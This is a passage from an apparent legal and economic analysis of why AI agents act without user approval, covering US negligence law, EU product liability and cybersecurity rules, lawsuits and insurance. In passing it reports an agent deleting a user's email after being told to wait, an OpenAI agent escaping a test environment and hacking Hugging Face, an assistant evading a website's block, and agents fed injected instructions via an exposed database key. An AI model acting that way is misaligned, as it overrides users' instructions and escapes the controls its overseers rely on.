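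People who work for free still have a duty to take reasonable care. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers from claims of ordinary negligence, but only if they work for a non-profit or a government body. It does not protect the organisation or cover gross negligence. OpenClaw had no non-profit behind it during its first three months, so Steinberger could not have relied on the Act then. Unpaid contributors to the foundation might be able to now.

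Very few cases test how far a volunteer programmer's duty extends. The closest come from cryptocurrency, where a bug in open-source code can cost users millions of dollars. Variant lists negligence suits against the Maker Foundation and against the group behind bZx, a lending protocol that hackers robbed. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed claims in the bZx case to proceed on the theory that people who held the project's voting tokens could be liable as partners. The founders and token holders stood to profit, so they were not hobbyists.

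An English case came closer to the position of an unpaid developer. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, a company that said it had lost access to a large amount of bitcoin sued the developers of the currency's software, arguing that they had a duty to help it recover the coins. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that the argument was serious enough to go to trial. The company dropped the case before trial, so the question remains open.

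None of these cases produced a judgment against an unpaid developer for a bug. A volunteer who releases an agent without approval prompts therefore faces a small legal risk that is hard to estimate. A company faces a larger risk, mainly because it has enough money to be worth suing.

Compared with open-source makers, companies face the most extra liability for bodily injury and damage to physical property, which agents that manage email and files rarely cause. Most victims of the losses those agents do cause would recover little from either kind of maker. The table shows the likely position in American law, assuming the victim can prove the agent caused the harm and courts would treat a company's agent as a product.

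| Victim | Harm | From a company | From volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Lost data, time or money | Often a few hundred dollars at most, unless a court rejects the cap | Usually nothing, unless the licence fails to bind the user and the user proves carelessness |
| User | Bodily injury | Possibly full damages, with proof of a defect or carelessness, because courts are reluctant to enforce caps on injury claims | Possibly damages, with proof of carelessness, up to what the volunteers can pay |
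| Deployer | Its own lost data, time or money | The capped sum, or whatever it negotiated | Usually nothing |
| Deployer | Compensation it owes to others | Usually little, apart from some intellectual property claims | Usually nothing |
| Third party | Bodily injury or damage to physical property | Full damages, with proof of a defect or carelessness | Damages, with proof of carelessness, up to what the volunteers can pay |
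| Third party | Lost data | Uncertain, because courts may not treat data as property | Equally uncertain, and only with proof of carelessness |
| Third party | Loss of money alone | Usually nothing, though some states allow negligence claims | The same, up to what the volunteers can pay |

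## The European rules on software liability and open-source stewards

European law distinguishes companies from volunteers more sharply than American law does. From December 9, 2026, a company that supplies defective software in the European Union must compensate people for certain kinds of harm, however careful it was and whatever its licence says. Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business are exempt. Because the change raises liability for companies but not for volunteers, it is close to an experiment that tests the legal explanation of the autonomy gap. How good a test it is depends on how much of the harm caused by agents the new rules cover.

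*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the rules and replaces a 1985 product liability law. A directive sets what the 27 member states' own laws must achieve, so victims will sue under national law, such as Germany's or Croatia's, rather than under the directive itself. Member states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive except where it allows them to.

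### Software as a product

The 1985 law defined products as movable goods, and lawyers long disagreed about whether that included software. The new directive lists software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state that software includes AI systems and is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. An agent hosted by Google and an agent installed on a laptop are therefore both products. Whether they are products under American law remains uncertain.

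The maker of a defective agent is liable, and so is the maker of a component that made the agent defective. If either is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the maker's authorised representative. A company counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on an agent someone else built, or if it substantially modifies a product and then supplies it.

A product remains within its maker's control after release for as long as the maker can send out updates. During that time, the maker is liable for defects that an update introduces or that a missing safety update leaves in place. A company that removed a confirmation step in an update could not defend itself by showing that the agent was safe when the customer first installed it.

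### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, and they consider the product's design, instructions, foreseeable use and ability to learn. Unlike most American courts, they do not require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design. The existence of a better product does not prove a defect, so pointing to a more cautious rival agent would help a claimant but would not settle the case.

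Several recitals are relevant to agents that act without asking. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, so a model's unpredictability is no defence. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A user who approves the fortieth request of the day without reading it has lapsed in much the same way, so an approval prompt that people predictably click through may not protect the manufacturer.

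Prompts still have some value as a way to place blame. A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm, but not because of what a third party did, such as a hacker who exploited a security flaw. If a user carelessly clicks "approve" and a defective agent deletes a neighbour's family photographs from a shared drive, the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes the neighbour. The maker could still argue that an agent which asked clearly before deleting was not defective, but that argument depends on the quality of the prompt, and a record of the user's approval would not be enough.

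Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, since makers themselves publish warnings about it. Finland's draft law leaves the defence out, according to the law firm Covington (2025).

### Help with proof

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But agents keep sparse records and few victims could explain how one works, so the directive helps claimants in four steps:

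1. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The maker may have to compile new documents from the records it holds.
2. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
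3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of it.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. Suppose a European user tells a company's agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, as Summer Yue told OpenClaw, and the agent deletes her private email. She could argue that the agent obviously malfunctioned. If the court agreed, it would presume the defect, and since lost email is the typical result of such a defect, it would presume the causal link too. The company would then have to show that its agent had worked as people are entitled to expect.

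Some countries may make this even easier. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive" from the fourth step in their drafts. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* describes the Swedish reading of the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof. Both law firms advise the companies that would be defendants, and no court has yet applied the rules.

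These rules raise the share of the harm that a maker can expect to pay for. In the earlier worked example, a maker that expected to pay for a quarter of it skipped the safeguard and let its agent take 83% of its actions without approval (a = 0.83), causing harm of 27.8 thousand dollars a year. Suppose the presumptions raise that quarter to three quarters. With the safeguard, the maker's profit is 100a − 50a² − 0.75 × 20a² − 5, which peaks at 33.5 thousand dollars when a = 0.77. Without the safeguard, its profit is at most 31.3 thousand, so the maker buys it and harm falls to 11.8 thousand. Harm drops by more than half while autonomy hardly changes, because the maker responds mainly by making mistakes reversible. A strong liability rule could therefore work well even if agents' default settings barely change.

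### No contracting out

Makers cannot limit or exclude this liability by contract, and member states cannot cap it. The 1985 law had a similar ban, but it was of little use to people harmed by software because it was unclear whether software counted as a product. A European with a valid claim under the directive could ignore the caps in the AI companies' consumer terms, such as Google's limit of $200 or a year's fees.

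The directive also drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, so people can now claim for smaller losses. Few would sue over them individually, but consumer organisations can bring a single action for many victims. In Austria, such an action needs at least 50 consumers, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). An update that wiped private files on thousands of computers could easily meet that minimum.

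### The harms that the directive leaves out

The directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only natural persons can claim, so a company whose systems an agent destroys cannot seek compensation under it.

The directive excludes compensation for property used exclusively for work, and for data used for work at all. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to reduce the risk of too many lawsuits. If an agent ruins a laptop used for both work and private life, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for files used for both. A photographer also could not claim for a lost archive that was part of her business.

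Under the directive, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. The directive does not help those customers recover the money.

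The table assumes in each case that the agent was defective and that the victim lives in a country that has adopted the rules.

| What the agent does | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes | The data are private |
| Empties an inbox that its owner uses for work and private mail | No | The owner uses the data partly for work |
| Destroys a professional photographer's archive | No | The data are for work |
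| Turns off the heating in winter, so that a home's pipes burst | Yes | This is damage to property |
| Commits its user to a sponsorship he cannot afford | No | The loss is purely economic |
| Forwards private messages to an attacker | No | This is a privacy harm, for which data protection law may offer a separate claim |
| Takes down a company's systems | No | The victim is not a natural person |

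Even when a loss is covered, compensation may be small. If the victim has a backup, or can download the data again for free, there is normally no material loss. Otherwise the victim can claim the cost of recovering or restoring the data. Whether they can also claim for distress depends on national law, so a family that loses its only photographs of a dead relative could receive very little.

These gaps can cancel most of the effect of the presumptions. Suppose the directive covers only a tenth of the harm in the worked example, and nobody can claim for the rest. If the maker expects to pay for three quarters of that tenth instead of a quarter, *a* falls from 0.98 to 0.94, and the maker skips the safeguard either way. The true share of harm that the directive covers is unknown, but most agent accidents reported in the news have involved work data, money or companies.

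Victims can still bring contract or negligence claims for the other losses under national law, though countries differ in how readily they compensate purely financial losses. According to Faegre Drinker, it was unsettled in June 2026 whether Germans could bring ordinary fault-based claims alongside claims under the new rules.

### Where and when the rules apply

By early December 2026, at least five countries had passed the necessary laws: Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Germany. Hungary was first, in December 2025. The German parliament passed its law in October 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of the country's product liability law since 1989.

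Many other countries were late. In its late November tracker, Wolf Theiss listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported drafts in Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Sweden, early steps in Estonia, France, Ireland and Latvia, and no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have finished since. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not rewrite that law.

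The rules apply to products that makers place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 law still governs earlier products, which could include agents already on sale. A large enough update can bring an old product under the new law. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, the update must change the product's purpose, type or performance in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also increase the risk or create a new one. Letting an agent pay bills that it could previously only display might qualify. So for a while, a company that loosens an existing agent's default may take on more liability than one that leaves it unchanged.

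### The open-source exemption

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Neither the licence nor the price alone decides whether the exemption applies. A company that gives away an open-source agent to win customers for its paid services is probably supplying it commercially.

According to the directive's recitals, people who write or contribute open-source code do not place it on the market by doing so. Nor do people who publish it in an open repository, unless they do so in the course of business. The directive in principle also excludes non-profit organisations, unless they supply software in the course of business. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, or collects personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

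When a company builds exempt open-source code into a product, a person harmed by a defect in that code can claim compensation from the company, but not from the volunteers who wrote it, who never placed anything on the market. The company is unlikely to recover the money from the volunteers, because the directive allows recourse only against those who are liable under it. Microsoft is in this position with Scout, which it built on OpenClaw's code.

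Small software businesses have no such exemption, but a manufacturer that uses their software in its product may agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from them. Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts left out the provision allowing this. The German government thought it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

The exemption for the agent does not cover the commercial model that OpenClaw users often connect to it. A victim who cannot claim from the project could therefore try the model's developer, much as patients turned to DuPont when the maker of their jaw implants went bankrupt. The developer would answer that the model worked normally and that the missing approval prompt was a choice in the agent's design. The developer would often be right, and the victim would then have no product claim against anyone.

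### Open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices, created a legal category for organisations that support widely used open-source code, which fall between volunteers and manufacturers. An open-source steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to provide sustained support for developing specific open-source products intended for commercial use, and which ensures that those products remain viable. Individuals do not qualify. The commercial use can be somebody else's, as when companies build a foundation's free code into products they sell.

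Stewards have three main duties under the Act:

- to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- to cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market, and to give them that documentation on request;
- to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as far as the steward is involved in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers.

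For an exploited vulnerability, the Act requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available.

Manufacturers have to do much more than stewards. They must assess the risks of their products, supply security updates and ship a configuration that is secure by default. If they break the main rules, authorities can fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stewards are exempt from fines, though an authority can order them to correct a failure.

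The reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of the Act will apply from December 11, 2027. The article that extends reporting to stewards applies only from the later date, so a steward might argue that it need not report yet. National preparations are also still under way. A German parliamentary committee approved the bill that implements the Act only in mid-October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

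A steward owes these duties to regulators, and breaching them does not by itself give a victim a right to compensation. If a manufacturer breaches a security rule, a victim can use the breach to obtain a presumption of defect under the product liability directive. A victim has no product liability claim against a steward whose software is exempt, and would have to sue for negligence under national law, where the lack of a security policy could at most be evidence of carelessness.

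The duties also have little to do with how much an agent does alone. They concern weaknesses that attackers exploit, and nobody attacked Yue's agent when it deleted her email. A steward could write a good vulnerability policy, report every attack on time and still ship an agent that runs commands without asking the user.

### The AI Act and the liability law that failed

The EU's AI Act also favours open source. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are prohibited, high-risk (such as those that select job applicants) or subject to transparency rules (such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI). The Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems. An agent that sorts private email would rarely count as high-risk, so the Act doesn't explain why a company's agent asks for approval and OpenClaw doesn't.

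A separate exemption covers open-source models. Their developers do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2.

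None of these rules compensates victims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Because the proposal built on national negligence law, it could have helped victims recover some losses that product liability leaves out, including financial losses where national law compensates them.

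The Commission dropped its proposal for AI liability rules in 2025, but incidents involving agents have revived the debate. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In late October, lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The new product liability rules would already apply if an agent caused a house fire, but cases in which an agent causes only financial loss are harder.

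Regulators can put pressure on companies even when no victim sues, and the Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the AI Act. If one of these developers tightened its consumer agent's default settings this winter, an outsider could not easily tell whether it was responding to regulators or to the new liability rules.

### Four makers under the same rules

The product liability directive does not cover a lone developer who publishes an agent for free, as Peter Steinberger did in OpenClaw's first three months, as long as no business is involved. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties for open-source stewards do not apply to individuals either. The developer can still face a negligence claim under national law. In Germany, someone who gives something away is generally liable to the recipient only for intent or gross negligence. Lawyers often treat free software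 as a gift, so a user would have a weak claim even if the licence's disclaimer were invalid.

**The OpenClaw Foundation** is probably exempt too, because it is a non-profit that gives the software away. Paid staff and large donors do not change that by themselves. It would be more likely to lose the exemption if it sold a hosted version, or used personal data from users' agents for some other purpose. A claimant might also argue that the project serves OpenAI's business, since OpenAI is a major donor and employs Steinberger, who still directs the software. No court has considered this argument. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the foundation looks like a steward, because it exists to support one open-source product that companies such as Microsoft build on commercially. But it is based in America and exempt from fines, so European authorities have little power over it.

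**A company that sells a packaged OpenClaw**, with an installer and customer support, is a manufacturer under both laws. It is strictly liable for defects in the foundation's code as well as its own. If it sells software for customers' own machines, it must also ship a secure default configuration from December 2027. It is unclear whether an agent that runs commands without approval can be "secure by default". If it can't, a victim of an attack on the agent could use the company's breach of this requirement to have a court presume a defect. A small company may have too few assets for the risk of liability to influence it much.

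A company that makes an agent, such as Google, has the same product liability and can afford to pay damages. The Cyber Resilience Act covers apps and the remote processing they depend on, but mostly excludes services that run only on a website.

The explanations of the autonomy gap predict different responses from these makers. The predictions below again assume that each explanation operates alone.

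| Maker | Liability sets autonomy | Security and demand set autonomy | Makers use autonomy to place blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone developer | No change | Changes only if the users or the risks change | No change; the documentation continues to make the user responsible |
| OpenClaw Foundation | No change while the exemption looks safe | Tightens if the audience becomes less technical, and loosens if defences improve | Little change, perhaps with clearer warnings |
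| Seller of a packaged OpenClaw | Stricter than the foundation's version, if the seller has assets to lose | Strict for businesses, permissive for hobbyists | More prompts that record an informed choice, and better logs |
| Corporate agent | Tightens for actions that could destroy private data or cause physical harm | No change in December | Prompts become more specific, because warnings and routine clicks protect the maker less |

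The foundation's row is the least useful because all three explanations are consistent with its default staying the same. The packaged version is more useful because its seller uses the same code as the foundation and faces the same hostile text, but has much more liability. If the seller also serves hobbyists and still adds approval prompts, customer demand is unlikely to be the reason. If it serves businesses, the comparison is of little use because those customers would probably have wanted prompts anyway.

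The directive covers some actions of a company's AI agent and not others, which allows a finer test. A company that fears product claims has a new reason to make its agent ask before deleting private photographs, but not before making a purchase, where the loss would be purely economic. The new rules should also affect the company's consumer agent more than its business agent, since they exclude work data. A security team would have no reason to make either distinction. If companies add prompts for both purchases and deletions, or for both business and private users, the directive is probably not the reason.

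Unchanged defaults would be harder to interpret. Gemini Agent already asks before deleting an email, so Google may have nothing to add. Other companies may respond by adding backups and an undo button. Some may keep their most autonomous agents out of Europe. The law would then have affected which agents Europeans can buy without changing the default of any agent on sale.

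## Whether lawsuits, insurers and business customers press makers to limit agents

A liability rule can change how much autonomy an agent has by default only if the cost of harm reaches the people who set that default. Courts can impose that cost by awarding damages, insurers by charging more to cover a permissive agent, and business customers by refusing to use one.

### Lawsuits over what chatbots say

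Many of the people suing over AI complain about what a chatbot told them rather than actions it took. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada refused a refund under its actual policy, which was stated on another page of the site and ruled out claims after travel.

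In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

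Moffatt's loss was purely financial, which would often defeat a negligence claim. It was recoverable because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which somebody reasonably relies. An agent that deletes the wrong folder makes no such statement, so the people it harms may not be able to bring this kind of claim. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract but never produced the relevant terms, a mistake AI companies are unlikely to make.

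In February 2023, a year before the decision, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The employee was responding to a customer's complaint, and the planned update concerned the accuracy of an answer. The chatbot could not issue refunds, so the airline had no permissions to restrict.

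OpenAI faces much larger claims. On October 14, 2026, eight American states filed coordinated but separate suits against it, and private claimants filed five more complaints the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

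OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

These suits could be expensive because contractual caps protect a company least in cases of death and injury. They give OpenAI a strong reason to change how ChatGPT talks to children and people in distress, but an approval prompt before sending an email would not help it defend any of them. The pending suits also didn't stop OpenAI from expanding its agents. Around October 1 it began rolling out Dots, which Bernard and Hendrix describe as a new system of autonomous agents. But the launch doesn't show how often Dots asks for approval, and OpenAI might have made it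 more permissive if nobody had been suing.

### Lawsuits over what software does

*Mobley v. Workday* is more directly about autonomy. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's software scored and ranked them for employers, and in some cases rejected them automatically, in ways that discriminated by race, age, sex and disability. The case began in 2023 and survived its first challenge in 2024. In May 2025 the court let the age claims go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the latest version of the complaint, but she has not decided whether the software discriminated.

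Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California law if the employer using its software was not. In the June ruling, the judge held that a company that performs hiring tasks for an employer can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. This gives suppliers a reason to leave the final decision to their customers. Workday maintains that it already does, and told Reuters that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

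This is the kind of pressure the liability explanation predicts, but the case does not show that Workday reduced its software's autonomy in response. The pressure may also be weak. More than 80% of American employers use AI tools of this kind in hiring, but Claims Journal reports few lawsuits, partly because many applicants never learn that software assessed them. Lawyers at Duane Morris advise employers to audit the results for bias and check what their suppliers promise to reimburse, but don't suggest that a person approve each rejection.

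Patients have brought similar claims against health insurers, alleging that AI systems wrongly denied care their doctors had recommended. The defendant in those cases, as in Moffatt's, is the deployer. The most important case against the maker of a consumer agent is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, a start-up whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI assistant that searches Amazon's site for users. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it did not allow this. It brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A judge ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, but a federal appeals court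 suspended the order during the appeal.

In August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the lower court's order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, because the law punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation. The judges held that Perplexity's assistant was a tool and not a person. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the user who had accessed the site, with the assistant's help. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

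The judges limited their decision to these facts. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability. They also left open the possibility that the result would be different if a company controlled its assistant closely enough. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) therefore suggests only that the decision may give developers some protection.

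The ruling fits poorly with the blame-placing explanation. Amazon had argued that the assistant acted autonomously, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. The court attributed them to the user because the user had set the task. If other courts reason the same way, a maker will not need an approval prompt before each step to make the user responsible.

Perplexity's conduct also fits poorly with the idea that companies restrict their agents when somebody threatens to sue. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself. But shopping is one of the assistant's main uses, so Perplexity had much more to lose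 by giving way to Amazon than it would by adding a prompt before payment.

In September the appeals court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At about the same time, Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse could shop. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords.

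Amazon blocked Muse in one evening, while ten months of litigation had not kept Perplexity's assistant out. Website owners can therefore limit what an agent does without winning a lawsuit, at least if its maker doesn't evade the block. A block doesn't change the agent's default autonomy, but it reduces the number of sites where the agent can act.

| Dispute | Latest step | Would approval prompts have helped the defendant? |
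|---|---|---|
| Moffatt and Air Canada | Air Canada ordered to pay C$812.02, February 2024 | No, because the chatbot only gave information |
| States and individuals against OpenAI | New complaints, October 2026 | Mostly not, because the claims concern ChatGPT's advice and conversation |
| Mobley and Workday | Most claims allowed to proceed, June 2026 | Perhaps, if a recruiter had reviewed each rejection properly |
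| Amazon and Perplexity | Amended complaint, September 2026 | No, because Amazon objected to the assistant's presence even when the customer wanted it there |

Another dispute could arise over an agent's unapproved actions. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident in which one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios says the incident could draw scrutiny under consumer protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. The agent had escaped from a test environment, though, so the incident is better evidence of how OpenAI contains its unreleased models than of the default settings in its released products.

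### What a claimant would have to prove

Ryan Calo, a law professor, doubts that American courts will hold AI makers strictly liable. He told Axios that claimants would instead have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Carelessness is harder to prove while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security.

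Proving fault may be easier than agents' sparse records suggest. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, points out in the same article that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's data. An agent that deletes an inbox after its user has told it to wait has made a similarly obvious mistake. Fault is less obvious when an agent agrees to an expensive contract in pursuit of a vague goal, because a court would first have to decide what the user had authorised.

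The inference works best when one company controls the whole system. With OpenClaw, the accident might show that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the model, the agent's code or the user's settings. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the developer in such a supply chain knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it, while the user knows the task but may not know how the model fails. Lior thinks the leading AI labs are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy their models.

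Reed and colleagues also note that when a machine fails, its user's responsibility depends on whether they could foresee the risk and what precautions they took. A maker can know that agents sometimes delete the wrong folder without being able to predict which one. An approval prompt is a precaution against that whole class of mistakes, so a court could find the maker careless for leaving it out, even if the maker argues that nobody could have predicted the particular accident.

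### Proposals to change American law

American lawmakers have proposed both wider and narrower liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow federal product liability claims over them. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would make AI developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not users. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish specified information about it.

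Of these proposals, Rhode Island's would test the liability explanation most directly, because it covers harm to strangers, whom the market protects least. The RISE Act would shift responsibility towards professional deployers. They might then ask for more approval prompts, while makers would have less reason to supply them.

Congress has concentrated on other harms. According to Axios, the main federal law specific to AI so far is the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. On children's online safety, a Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care when they design features that keep minors engaged, but the House passed its KIDS Act without such a duty. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, sees "complete political gridlock in Washington" and argues that existing law can address much of the harm.

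California's AB 316, already in force, stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but it creates no new grounds for suing. Researchers would therefore learn much less from comparing the periods before and after it than they would from the same comparison for a strict liability statute.

### Insurers

A business that buys liability insurance pays for accidents through its premium, so insurers could influence autonomy even if hardly anybody sued. Whether they do depends on what they can observe. Suppose the business in the worked example is liable for all the harm its agent causes, has installed the safeguard and is fully insured. An insurer that can see the agent's settings charges a premium equal to the expected harm, 20a² thousand dollars a year. The business then faces the same choice as under strict liability, and lets the agent take 71% of its actions without approval.

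An insurer that can't see the settings has to charge careful and careless businesses the same premium. An extra unapproved action then costs the business nothing, so it stops requiring any approvals. Harm rises to $20,000 a year, so the insurer has to charge that much to break even. After paying for the safeguard and the premium, the business keeps $25,000 instead of $30,700. The business would be better off with a policy that required approval for the riskiest 29% of actions, as long as the insurer could check that it complied.

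Li argues that agents are currently hard to insure because records are thin and their behaviour is unpredictable, which also makes accidents hard to reconstruct. In his hypothetical example, an agent that writes emails for an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, would apply to that loss, while an agent that leaked its passwords would lead to a claim under a cyber policy. An approval prompt before sending would probably prevent the first loss but might do nothing to prevent the second.

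Insurers also face the risk that many agents will fail together. Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post messages to one another, accidentally exposed a database key in early 2026. Anyone who found the key could rewrite the posts that agents were reading and so feed instructions to thousands of them. An insurer that covered many of those agents could have received many claims at once.

Insurers can respond by refusing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. An exclusion leaves the business to bear the loss, which may make a solvent company more cautious with its agents. A company with few assets has less to lose, and without insurance its victims are less likely to be paid.

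Some insurers make cover depend on safeguards instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against a standard called AIUC-1. The standard includes controls to stop agents from taking unauthorised actions through their tools. This connects insurance to permissions more directly than any of the court cases do. But a company could satisfy this requirement by blocking or automatically filtering certain actions, without asking users for approval more often. The standard's existence also doesn't show that any maker has changed a default to get insurance.

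Insurance premiums put little pressure on volunteers who publish free agents, because those without insurance pay no premium, however permissive their agents' default settings are. Insurers are more likely to affect OpenClaw by requiring businesses that use it to change its settings.

### Businesses that deploy agents

Some survey evidence suggests that liability worries businesses. In 2020 a survey for the European Commission asked more than 9,000 firms about obstacles to using AI. Among firms that planned to use AI but had not yet started, 43% cited liability for damage, making it the most commonly cited obstacle from outside the firm.

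That survey predates today's agents, and it was about whether firms used AI at all. A firm that fears liability might postpone buying an agent, buy one with strict approval prompts, or buy a permissive one after getting its supplier to promise compensation. Of these, only buying an agent with strict approval prompts would reward a maker for limiting autonomy.

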